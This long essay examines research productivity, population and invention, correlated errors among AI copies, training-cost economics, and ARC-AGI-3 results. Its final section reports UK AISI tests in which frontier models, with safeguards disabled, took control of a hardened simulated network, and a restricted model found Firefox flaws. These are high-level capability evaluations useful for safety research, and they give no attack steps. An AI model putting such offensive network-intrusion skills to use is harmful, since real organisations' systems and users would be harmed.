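In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the decline in research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of a technology or economy divided by the number of researchers working to produce that growth. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling required more people than the last. *Burden of Knowledge*, a page of personal notes from noah's notes, gives their two best-known figures. Doubling the transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers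 as it did in the early 1970s, and research productivity across the whole American economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving roughly every 14 years.

Critics mostly accept that output per researcher has fallen but dispute the cause. The usual explanation is that the easy discoveries have been made and the remaining ones are harder. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable*, in Works in Progress, points out that researchers may also have become worse at making discoveries. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on LessWrong, similarly suggests that progress may take more resources because the problems are harder, but also because research has become less efficient. Funding agencies might be spending money badly, or good ideas might take longer to turn into products.

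New knowledge can also make old knowledge unnecessary. A chemistry student doesn't need to learn theories chemists have abandoned, and can learn from a good textbook in a week what took decades to discover. So the amount a newcomer has to learn grows more slowly than the total amount of knowledge, though the rising ages suggest it does grow.

Extra years of study alone can't explain most of the decline in research productivity. An inventor who works from 30 to 65 would lose 17 per cent of that career by starting six years later. For learning time alone to explain a 41-fold fall, researchers who once spent half their time on research would now have to spend about 1 per cent on it. Narrow specialisation may explain some of the rest, but many new advances are probably also harder to make, even for people who already know everything relevant.

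### How much free transmission could speed up discovery

Suppose that learning what others already know takes up a share s of all the time that goes into an advance. If people could learn k times faster and the rest of the work took as long as before, the pace of discovery would rise by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If transmission takes no time, k is infinite and the formula reduces to 1/(1 − s). If half the time goes into learning, instant transmission can at most double the pace, because the other half of the time is still needed.

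| Share of time spent learning what is known | Speed-up if learning is ten times faster | Speed-up if learning takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

A modern scientist could plausibly spend about half their time learning. Someone who studies from age 5 to 30, then does research until 65 and reads for a fifth of that time, spends 32 of those 60 years learning, or 53 per cent. Removing all of that learning time would give a speed-up of at most 2.1 times.

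The burden of knowledge raises this limit. If the share of time spent learning rises from a half to three quarters, the most that instant transmission could achieve rises from a doubling to a quadrupling. Instant transmission would therefore probably help a great deal if science has slowed mainly because there is too much to learn, but much less if the remaining discoveries are simply harder to make, because it doesn't shorten experiments or make the right hypothesis easier to guess.

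The bound holds only if the rest of the work stays the same, and it might not. A biologist who could learn all of chemistry without time or effort might notice connections that a team of specialists would miss, and so need fewer experiments. The losses of the leading scientists after 1914 suggest that knowing the best recent work makes research time more productive as well as longer. Effortless learning could also let many more people become researchers, which would speed up discovery even if no individual researcher worked faster.

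The bound is too generous for other reasons. Learning and discovery aren't fully separate, because people often find a new idea while struggling to understand an old one. Some of the years of education also go into growing up, which better teaching can't shorten much.

The spread of known techniques has a different limit, the gap between average and best practice. In the town of ten carpenters, free transmission would raise output once, by a factor of about 1.8. The gain could be far larger in a trade where most people are far behind the best, but it would still come only once per new technique.

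### Where the historical evidence runs out

Estimates from small changes in cost are a poor guide to the effects of very large changes. Biasi and Moser found that each 10 per cent fall in a book's price was associated with 39 to 45 per cent more citations, depending on the comparison. Cutting a price from $100 to $1 takes about 44 successive cuts of 10 per cent. If each cut raised citations by 40 per cent, the total would increase more than two-million-fold, which is absurd because at some point everyone who could use the book has it.

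After that, something else limits progress, as laboratory space did for the chemists. Iaria and colleagues think the main barrier to access today is finding the important papers among the millions published each year, and making every paper free would not help with that.

The historical changes also took a long time to have their full effect. Scientists began borrowing the reprinted German books about four years after the programme started, and the printing cities Dittmar studied took a century to build most of their lead. Part of the delay came from printing, shipping and finding buyers, and part from the time people needed to learn.

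In VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change*, Dittmar calls printing arguably the closest historical parallel to the internet. The internet has cut the cost of copying a text almost to zero, yet Bloom and colleagues' figures show that research productivity kept falling as it spread. Productivity might have fallen faster without the internet, but cheaper copying has not been enough to reverse the trend.

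Printing, guilds, wars and public collections changed how easily people could obtain a book, a paper, a sample or a teacher, but people still had to do the learning themselves. A student with free access to every chemistry paper needs years to become a chemist, and there is no historical evidence of what would happen if those years were no longer necessary.

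## Whether many copies amount to many minds

Cheap books and open libraries help a fixed number of people learn from one another, but a developer can also add workers by running more copies of a model. Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, that adding workers this way would speed up cultural evolution enormously.

Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems as capable as people. It could run a million copies of its best engineer, while a central model absorbed what every copy learned. He expects such a company to outpace human ones because it would have far more workers to produce lucky mistakes, experiments and inventions, and what each one learned would reach the others intact. He supports this with Henrich's idea of the collective brain and with historical data suggesting that population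 size is the main influence on how fast a society produces ideas.

Patel calls the essay loose speculation and says he is "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms will work. His argument about ideas depends on whether larger human populations really invented more and whether a million copies of one model would invent like a million people.

### Population and invention

An invention costs the same to make however many people end up using it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, wrote this as:

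growth rate of technology = g × p

Here p is the population and g is the inventiveness of the average person. Kremer also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. In his model, output on a fixed amount of land is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the last. Output per person is then A/p^(1−α). If it always returns to the same level, p^(1−α) has to rise in step with A, which gives:

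growth rate of population = g × p/(1 − α)

So a larger population should grow by a larger percentage each year. Historical figures roughly fit this. The world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC and was growing by 0.0045 per cent a year. By 1960 it had 3 billion, about 750 times as many, and was growing by 2 per cent a year, a rate about 450 times as high. Growth has slowed since then, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes.

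The ancient figures are rough estimates, and Kremer accepts that some other variable, or a series of particular events, might explain the acceleration. He therefore also compared societies that could not learn from one another. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. For the table, Kremer chose g/(1 − α) to make the model match the Old World's density, then calculated the densities of the other regions.

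| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, then Australia and finally Tasmania. On Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four larger regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

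Those odds leave out the other advantages of a larger land mass, which has more climates and more kinds of plants and animals that people might domesticate. It would probably have come first even if the number of inventors didn't matter. The model also underestimates the population density of the Americas by a factor of more than six. Kremer gets 0.2 by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa separately, and he calls his assumptions "heroic". The archaeological evidence is also disputed, for example in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016).

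The economist Charles Jones proposed a different equation for technology, which matters more for Patel's argument:

growth rate of technology = g × p/A^(1−φ)

Kremer's version is the case where φ is 1. If φ is less than 1, each percentage improvement gets harder as technology advances, so progress slows if the population stays fixed. A company that started running a million copies would then get a burst of inventions that faded unless the number of copies kept growing. This is hard to rule out with the long-run data, because even in an extreme case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, Kremer finds that population growth would be proportional to about p^(2/3) instead of p.

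Both equations share an assumption that is reasonable for people and doubtful for copies: that each extra inventor has a separate chance of success.

### Larger groups in the laboratory

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size. According to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, 366 male students watched a video on how to draw either an arrowhead or a fishing net, the harder of the two, and then played a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or 16. In each of 15 rounds they drew one of the tools, and the computer calculated how much food it would catch. They could then see their teammates' scores and spend 40 seconds studying how one teammate had drawn a tool. In the last three rounds, the groups of eight and 16 did best at producing at least one accurate arrowhead and one accurate net.

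Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The disagreement was about what to expect from a group whose members are no better than anyone else. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated that a lone player would have an 80 per cent chance of drawing only the easy arrowhead by the end. The chance that both members of a pair would do so is 0.8², or 64 per cent, and for all 16 members of a larger group it is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3 per cent. A group of 16 will therefore almost always have somebody who can still draw a net, even if its members are no more skilful than those of a pair.

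The results fitted this calculation. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to draw nets, but the difference could have been due to chance. The group's advantage came from its many separate attempts and would have vanished if all 16 players had always made the same choice.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Derex and Mesoudi's *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* cites five experiments, from four research groups, in which larger groups did better, and two that point the other way. In one of the five, Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (2014), people solved jigsaw puzzles in a chain. Scores improved from one generation to the next when each person could see three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation, but not when they could see only one.

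Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with 543 people making paper planes. Over eight generations, the planes flew 1.21 metres further in chains where each person learned from one earlier plane. Chains where each person learned from two or four planes did not reliably improve, although the larger sets usually included a better plane. People copied less accurately when they had more planes to look at, and Fay and colleagues think the extra planes may have overloaded their working memory.

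Derex and Mesoudi object that the participants had to study every plane for a fixed time, whereas learners in Henrich's model choose the best expert. They seem right that larger groups help when learners can find the best example and concentrate on it, which would explain why the studies conflict. Software could do this well, since a program with a reliable way to score designs can test ten thousand and pass on only the best.

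### When groups share too much

Passing on only the winner can cause a different problem. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) gave 144 students a game about mixing remedies for a virus. They played in groups of six, and each player had 72 turns, mixing three ingredients each turn. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures produced a new ingredient, and each new ingredient opened a separate line of better remedies, A or B. Each line stopped after three discoveries unless somebody combined the third ingredients from both lines.

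In twelve of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures and scores after every turn. Each of the other twelve groups was split into three pairs. For the first 36 turns, players saw only their partner's results, and after that individual players made short visits to other pairs.

| | Everyone connected | Three pairs with later visits |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third discovery in line A | 50% | 92% |
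| Reached the third discovery in line B | 33% | 67% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58% |

The connected groups led early on, but on average they had found their best remedy by turn 35. Players took up a teammate's useful new ingredient within two turns nearly 70 per cent of the time, so everyone soon abandoned whichever line of discovery was behind. Seven of the divided groups reached both third discoveries, and all seven then combined them.

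Five divided groups failed, and in three of them all the pairs happened to follow the same line. If each pair had picked a line by coin toss, this would have happened a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of twelve. Players did not choose entirely at random, though. More groups progressed along line A, perhaps because people tended to put warm-coloured ingredients together.

Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress required combining two lines of recipes, and copying a recipe was easy and exact. They acknowledge that small isolated groups in real life lose skills, and they expect some intermediate amount of contact to work best. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had earlier found that better-connected groups did better in a game about searching a map for the most valuable spot. Players in that game could jump anywhere on the map, so a group that settled too early on a mediocre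 spot could still find a better one. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports a related trade-off in a simulation, where better-connected groups became more proficient but at fewer things.

There is some similar evidence from machines. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument that reinforcement learning agents are best at finding inventions that build on one another when the pattern of who shares with whom keeps changing.

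Patel's company would resemble the fully connected groups, since he describes each AI as able to "perfectly mind meld with every other". This sharing should spread any improvement very quickly, but it could also make the whole company drop a promising approach because another was slightly ahead at the time.

### A thousand attempts by one model

Copies of one model may have little variety to lose. Suppose three models each solve 10 per cent of a set of hard problems on the first try. Model R has an independent one in ten chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Model S always solves the same tenth of the problems and can never solve the rest, because it lacks some idea that they require. Model M can solve only half the problems, and has a one in five chance of solving each of those on any attempt. The table shows how many problems each model solves at least once.

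| Attempts at each problem | Model R | Model S | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 45% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 50% |

Running a thousand copies makes Model R an excellent problem solver but doesn't help Model S. A developer can't distinguish the two by giving each model one attempt, and has to repeat the same problems many times to see which ones are never solved. The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise a correct solution.

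Where nobody can check the answer, as with a sales forecast, the obvious approach is to average many estimates. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, then n copies are as useful as this many independent ones:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 9.9 independent estimates and a million copies to about 10. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. A hundred human forecasters whose errors had a correlation of 0.02 would be equivalent to about 34 independent estimates, more than the million copies. These correlations are invented for illustration, but they show why a large headcount can be a poor measure of how much independent judgement a company has.

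### How alike language models are

In 2025 several teams measured the similarity between different models and found it surprisingly high. Copies of a single model have the same weights, so they are presumably at least as similar to one another as models from different companies are.

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend using a measure that adjusts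 for each model's accuracy.

Some of this agreement comes from the tests rather than from a weakness the models share. Some questions have a wrong official answer, so good models will agree on the right one and all be marked wrong. Test writers also choose wrong options that look plausible, and people fall for the same ones as models do.

The similarity also appears where there is no correct answer. Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. This is particularly worrying for Patel's argument because the models were free to differ and the experimenters were already sampling at random.

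### Ways to make copies differ

Like copies of a model, human inventors aren't independent. Physicists learn from the same textbooks and often make the same wrong assumption for decades. Patel's argument depends only on copies varying enough for their huge numbers to matter, and developers can create that variety in several ways.

Random sampling is the easiest way to make copies of a model try different approaches. It works when the model gives the right idea a reasonable probability. If the crucial step has a one in a thousand chance, a thousand attempts will find it about 63 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a billion, even a million attempts will find it only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature makes unlikely good steps more common, but also the far more numerous bad ones.

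Instructions can make a larger difference. A developer can tell one copy to look for a proof and another to look for a counterexample, or forbid each team to use an approach another team has chosen. In the remedy game, an instruction like this would have kept the three pairs from all following line A. But instructions can't supply an idea the model lacks, and whoever writes them has to know which alternatives are worth trying. If another copy writes them, they may reflect the same gaps.

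Copies can add new knowledge when their experiences differ. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that a program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. A million copies of that program in a data centre could not have predicted it either, but one copy with access to a laboratory could have found out. Copies that work in different hospitals, factories or markets will likewise collect facts that the others don't have, so large numbers of them help in much the way Kremer's model assumes.

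Developers can also train copies to specialise. Patel expects a company to do this for complex skills, though he thinks its specialists would share most factual knowledge because facts take so little space to store. Specialists with different training should make less similar mistakes, but they will still share the base model's errors.

### Recombining copies that have drifted apart

The more a copy's weights change, the less it resembles the other copies and the harder it is to combine its skills with theirs. Merging specialized copies usually loses some of their skill, and distilling them into one model takes more training.

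A developer can keep copies compatible by leaving their weights unchanged and letting each copy build up its own notes. The developer can then combine what the copies learned by giving every copy all the notes. But the notes change only what the model reads, so copies with the same weights will often draw the same mistaken conclusions from them.

Exchanging finished work is another way around the problem. Derex and Boyd mention the bench vise, which combines a screw with a lever. Whoever first made one needed a screw and a lever, but not the skills of the people who invented them. AI systems with very different weights could exchange programs, proofs and measurements in the same way. Such exchange suits mathematics and software better than negotiation or craft work, where more of the skill stays with whoever did the job.

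Patel describes a central model that constantly sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn, through summaries, direct exchange of internal representations or edits to the weights. The more often it does this, the less time any copy has to develop an unusual idea far enough to compete with the standard one. In a footnote, Patel partly acknowledges the value of a narrower channel, suggesting that AI systems might do better to communicate in discrete tokens because that forces them to compress what they know into an insight. Genewein and colleagues leave open how varied future AI agents will be. They describe one possible future with a huge collective of fairly similar agents that share knowledge continuously, and another with extremely varied specialists organised by something like a market.

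Developers do have an advantage over human groups here. Once all six players in the remedy game had switched to one line, they had no way to forget it and explore the other afresh. A company can restart from a copy saved before the teams made contact. It can also isolate teams completely, running a hundred of them separately for a month before letting them see one another's results.

Competition between teams would not preserve variety by itself. Patel suggests that a company might give more money and computing power to departments that perform better. Suppose it starts with 64 different departments and, after each round, replaces the worse half with copies of the better half. If copies perform alike, 32 kinds are left after one round and one after six. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, dealt with a similar problem by training against several separate pools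 of opponents, each of which made it learn particular strategies. According to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, this kept its players robust against varied opponents and helped them play nearly as well as human champions.

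## Whether sharing makes up for slow learning

A model needs thousands of times more text than a person does, but its developer can then run a million copies that are all as capable as the original. Many people who write about AI assume that the copying more than makes up for the slow learning. Their argument has five premises:

1. A model has to learn a skill only once, because every later copy already has it.
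2. Developers can gather enough practice for the model to learn the skill that one time.
3. Developers can share what the model has learned with little loss.
4. Many users need the same skill, so the cost of learning it is small for each of them.
5. The skills that would make AI dangerous meet all these conditions.

If the first four premises are true of a skill, slow learning only costs money, and the largest AI companies can afford it. The fifth matters for safety because the premises can hold for one skill and fail for another. A model that could never get enough practice to run a good restaurant might still be dangerous if it could easily get plenty of practice at breaking into computer networks.

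### Spreading the cost of training

Patel thinks models learn very inefficiently, but that training them can still be worthwhile for companies. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train someone who would reach retirement age early in the course and could only work on one project at a time. Training a model this way makes sense because it reads much faster than a person and its copies can work on billions of tasks.

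Suppose a model trains on 100 trillion tokens, and people use it for a billion sessions before its developer replaces it. That is 100,000 training tokens per session. A person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood and might then work 80,000 hours (40 years at 2,000 hours a year), which is 2,500 tokens per hour of work. If each session does an hour's work, the model would need 40 billion sessions to get down to 2,500 tokens per hour. If 100 million people each used it for an hour every working day, that would take 400 working days, or about 19 months.

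By this count, a very popular model matches people at about the time its developer replaces it. But this count leaves out the cost of each token. A person needs 100,000 hours to hear and read 200 million words, while a computer processes the same number of tokens cheaply. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run costs $1 billion and that raising and educating a person costs $200,000. The person's training then costs $2.50 per working hour, and the model's costs $2.50 per session after 400 million sessions, a hundredth of the number in the earlier count.

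The calculation leaves out what people learn at work, too. At 2,000 words an hour, that would add 160 million tokens over a career and lower the break-even point to about 22 billion sessions. It also omits what companies spend on running the model, on the experiments before a large training run, and on experts who write sample answers.

The largest omission is that the calculation averages over every skill the model has. A company deciding whether to teach a model one more skill has to consider how many people will use it. Suppose the experts' examples and scoring guides for that skill cost $5 million. If 5 million people use the skill for an hour a week, the cost over a year is about 2 cents per hour of use. If only 500 people do, it is about $192 per hour.

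Companies therefore start with common skills. Patel found data suppliers advertising for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic merger reviews. He takes the AI companies' fast-growing revenue as a sign that common tasks are worth a great deal. But he thinks some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. He would also bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now, largely because AI complements their work.

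### Skills that models can't rehearse in parallel

Sharing the results of practice among copies helps only if a developer can provide that practice. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a model can learn a task well by reinforcement learning only if the task has a clear test of success and is "grindable", meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it at once from an identical starting point.

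In programming, an engineer can remove a feature from a piece of software, make a thousand copies of what remains, and have a thousand agents try to put the feature back. A program tests each result. Because every attempt starts from the same point, the training program can identify which choices led to success.

Finding out which of two methods works better takes many attempts when the difference between them is small. If one succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent, a developer needs about 1,600 attempts with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Coding agents can make that many attempts in an afternoon, but some tasks allow very few. An American senator, for example, stands for election only once every six years.

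Patel's example of a task that is easy to check but hard to practise is running errands on a computer. Anyone can see whether an order went through, but Amazon would soon block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page. Developers therefore have to build imitations of shops, email programs and office software, which takes a lot of work. Patel expected quick progress once models could write the imitations themselves. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI called its new model the world's best at using computers. The claim is the company's own and doesn't show how the model learned, but it fits Patel's expectation that computer use would soon stop being an exception.

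He doubts that anyone can do the same for building a company, winning court cases, trading profitably or winning an election. Results may take months or years, the situation never repeats exactly, and opponents change their behaviour. Robotics has some of the same problems. Patel points out that a person can learn to control a robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work. Robots do better at fixed tasks. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate.

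AI companies are betting that a model doesn't need to rehearse every task, because training on enough different tasks that can be rehearsed may teach it to plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills in general. In Patel's most ambitious example, a model placed in Texas politics in 1948 would give Lyndon Johnson better advice about winning his Senate seat than he could give himself. Patel considers it an open question whether training generalises that far.

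Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is more sceptical. He cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, of one engineer spending a week on a task that fixes a single observed failure in a leading model. He argues that if training on one task improved performance on many others, companies would have shown it by now. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because a company that wanted a reliable product would pay for such fixes even if its model already generalised fairly well.

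Reed's more original point is that text about a task differs from a record of someone doing it. Chess commentary is a poor substitute for the moves themselves, and in his experience Claude writes persuasively about the board game Dominion but doesn't play it well. Programming is unusual because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. The public record of negotiation is mostly descriptions and advice. Building a laser from articles is difficult for a similar reason, and a model that learned faster from articles would still lack a record of the work being done.

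Simulation might supply the missing practice. In what Patel calls "dreaming", a model builds a simulation of the situation it faces and trains on that. His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after both had played for two hours. It needs little real experience because it learns a good model of the game and practises on that, playing dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one.

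An Atari game has a small set of fixed rules, and Patel acknowledges that simulating the world is much harder. Reed suspects that for some tasks it is impossible in principle. Nobody can record how customers will react to a new product before it exists, and the customers may not know either. Reed seems right about the details of a particular market, but a simulation might still be good enough to teach general habits, such as testing a price on a few customers first.

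### Knowledge that is useful in only one place

Some knowledge is easy enough to obtain but hardly worth sharing, because only one organisation can use it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could not run an economy well because much of what matters is such knowledge, known only to the person on the spot, such as which lorry is travelling half empty or which supplier has spare stock.

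Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens Hayek's case. Software can read old paper records, learn the unwritten habits of skilled workers from recordings, and find patterns that no person could. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from sales data.

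Sending sales data to head office answers Hayek's objection better than the objection about cost. Head office can learn a customer's preference this way, but that preference is still of no use to a shop in another town. The shops can share their method of finding out what customers want, but each still has to learn about its own customers from the few it has. Sample efficiency matters most for this kind of learning, because the developer can't spread its cost across shops.

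Somebody also has to want to collect the knowledge. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager studies local tastes partly because she could use what she learns if she fell out with the franchise. If head office can take over both the café and her knowledge, she loses that fallback and has less reason to make the effort. On the other side, head office can coordinate several cafés. They show that central ownership is certain to be better when:

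λ > 1 + 3α

λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when head office directs all the cafés together. α is the share of that effort's value she could get by working alone with her own café. If α is 0.2, central ownership is certain to win once coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. AI makes this rule apply to more businesses by turning local knowledge into something head office can own. The paper warns that this could weaken people's incentives to develop their own skills, which would eventually leave less for the AI systems to learn from.

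Companies may also refuse to hand over what they know. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, notes that AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. A firm whose advantage lies in its records doesn't want to teach a system that its rivals also use.

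Forethought suggests two ways an AI company could persuade a firm to share its data. The company could pay more for the data than the firm could earn by keeping it, since the trained system would be useful across the economy. Or the two could agree that a model trained on the firm's data will work only for that firm. Forethought finds the second more convincing, and it probably is, because the firm wouldn't have to sell its advantage. But it gives up most of the benefit of sharing, because each firm's model would have to learn from that firm's records alone, as a new employee does.

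### Learning within a session

If a model can learn a new task quickly from the material it is given in a session, developers don't need to gather practice for every task or worry that some tasks are rare. Supporters of the current approach see this as the main answer to both problems. They think a model learns how to learn once, from a huge body of training data, and then needs only a little data in each session.

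The best test of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, first gave the games to about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished.

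ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from the foundation's tests of the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations so the model can keep using them. The table gives the scores and approximate cost of each run.

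| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier model had used the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent, still about eight times as high. The previous record was 30.16 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The harness alone also makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes achieving that gain with GPT-5.6 Sol by keeping its reasoning and compressing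 its context.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person or fewer. It had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

So a current model can learn some unfamiliar things from no more experience than a person needs. The games are small, though, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Developers can also train models on similar puzzles, so part of the speed may come from earlier practice, just as a teenager learning to drive draws on earlier experience.

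The difference between the harnesses also matters for sharing, because notes are what a model could most easily pass to its other copies, and Astra did much worse when its notes were all it could keep. Its hidden reasoning may well be ordinary text, so this doesn't show that the missing lessons were impossible to write down. But the model, like the laser builders, didn't write down everything it would need, and that is enough to limit sharing through notes.

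When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first few suggestions are bad. It begins to pick up his style after he has rewritten some paragraphs, but it loses this when the session ends, and he has to start again. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that Patel could solve this by putting more work into his tools. That seems true of a writing style, which a few good examples convey, but is less convincing for the judgement that someone builds up over six months in a job.

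Patel estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of an AI company's computing goes into serving users, and almost none of that work makes the model better. Merging copies that had each learned from different users would usually lose some of their skill. Genewein and colleagues describe an alternative in which a developer replays many lifetimes of recorded experience to train one specialist, then runs as many copies of it as needed. This works best for common skills, because the recordings must exist and suit the job.

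### Which dangerous skills fit the argument

The four skills that come up most often in discussions of dangerous AI are attacking computer networks, doing AI research, persuading people and doing laboratory biology. They differ widely in how easily a model can practise them.

| Skill | Can many copies practise at once? | What shows success | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Yes, on simulated networks | A program | Minutes to days |
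| AI research | Yes for small experiments, no for the largest training runs | Test scores and researchers' judgement | Hours to months |
| Persuasion | Yes, but each attempt takes a person's time | People's opinions before and after | Minutes, or weeks for lasting effects |
| Laboratory biology | Only with enough equipment and materials | A physical result | Days to weeks |

Cyber-attack fits the premises best. An engineer can copy a simulated network as easily as any other software, reset it after each attempt and check automatically whether the attacker got in. The same skill also applies in many places, because thousands of organisations run the same operating systems.

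The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Security specialists reviewed the network's design, and its builders deliberately left no route in. The models had to take control of the research department's Windows systems without any hints about how to do it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

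According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while one by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be the time of its fastest run. The test network had taken five months to design and build. AISI said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier test networks.

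By Patel's count, 73.1 million tokens is more than a third of the language a person takes in by adulthood, though the 73.1 million may include repeated readings of the same text. People would call that slow learning, but at a cost of $168 the slowness hardly matters.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than the builders intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Human defenders adapt, so they are harder to simulate than a network. But Haigh thinks the test network may have been better protected than many real ones.

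Finding software flaws is another part of the same skill. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Restricting access to one model delays the spread of this skill but does not stop it. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

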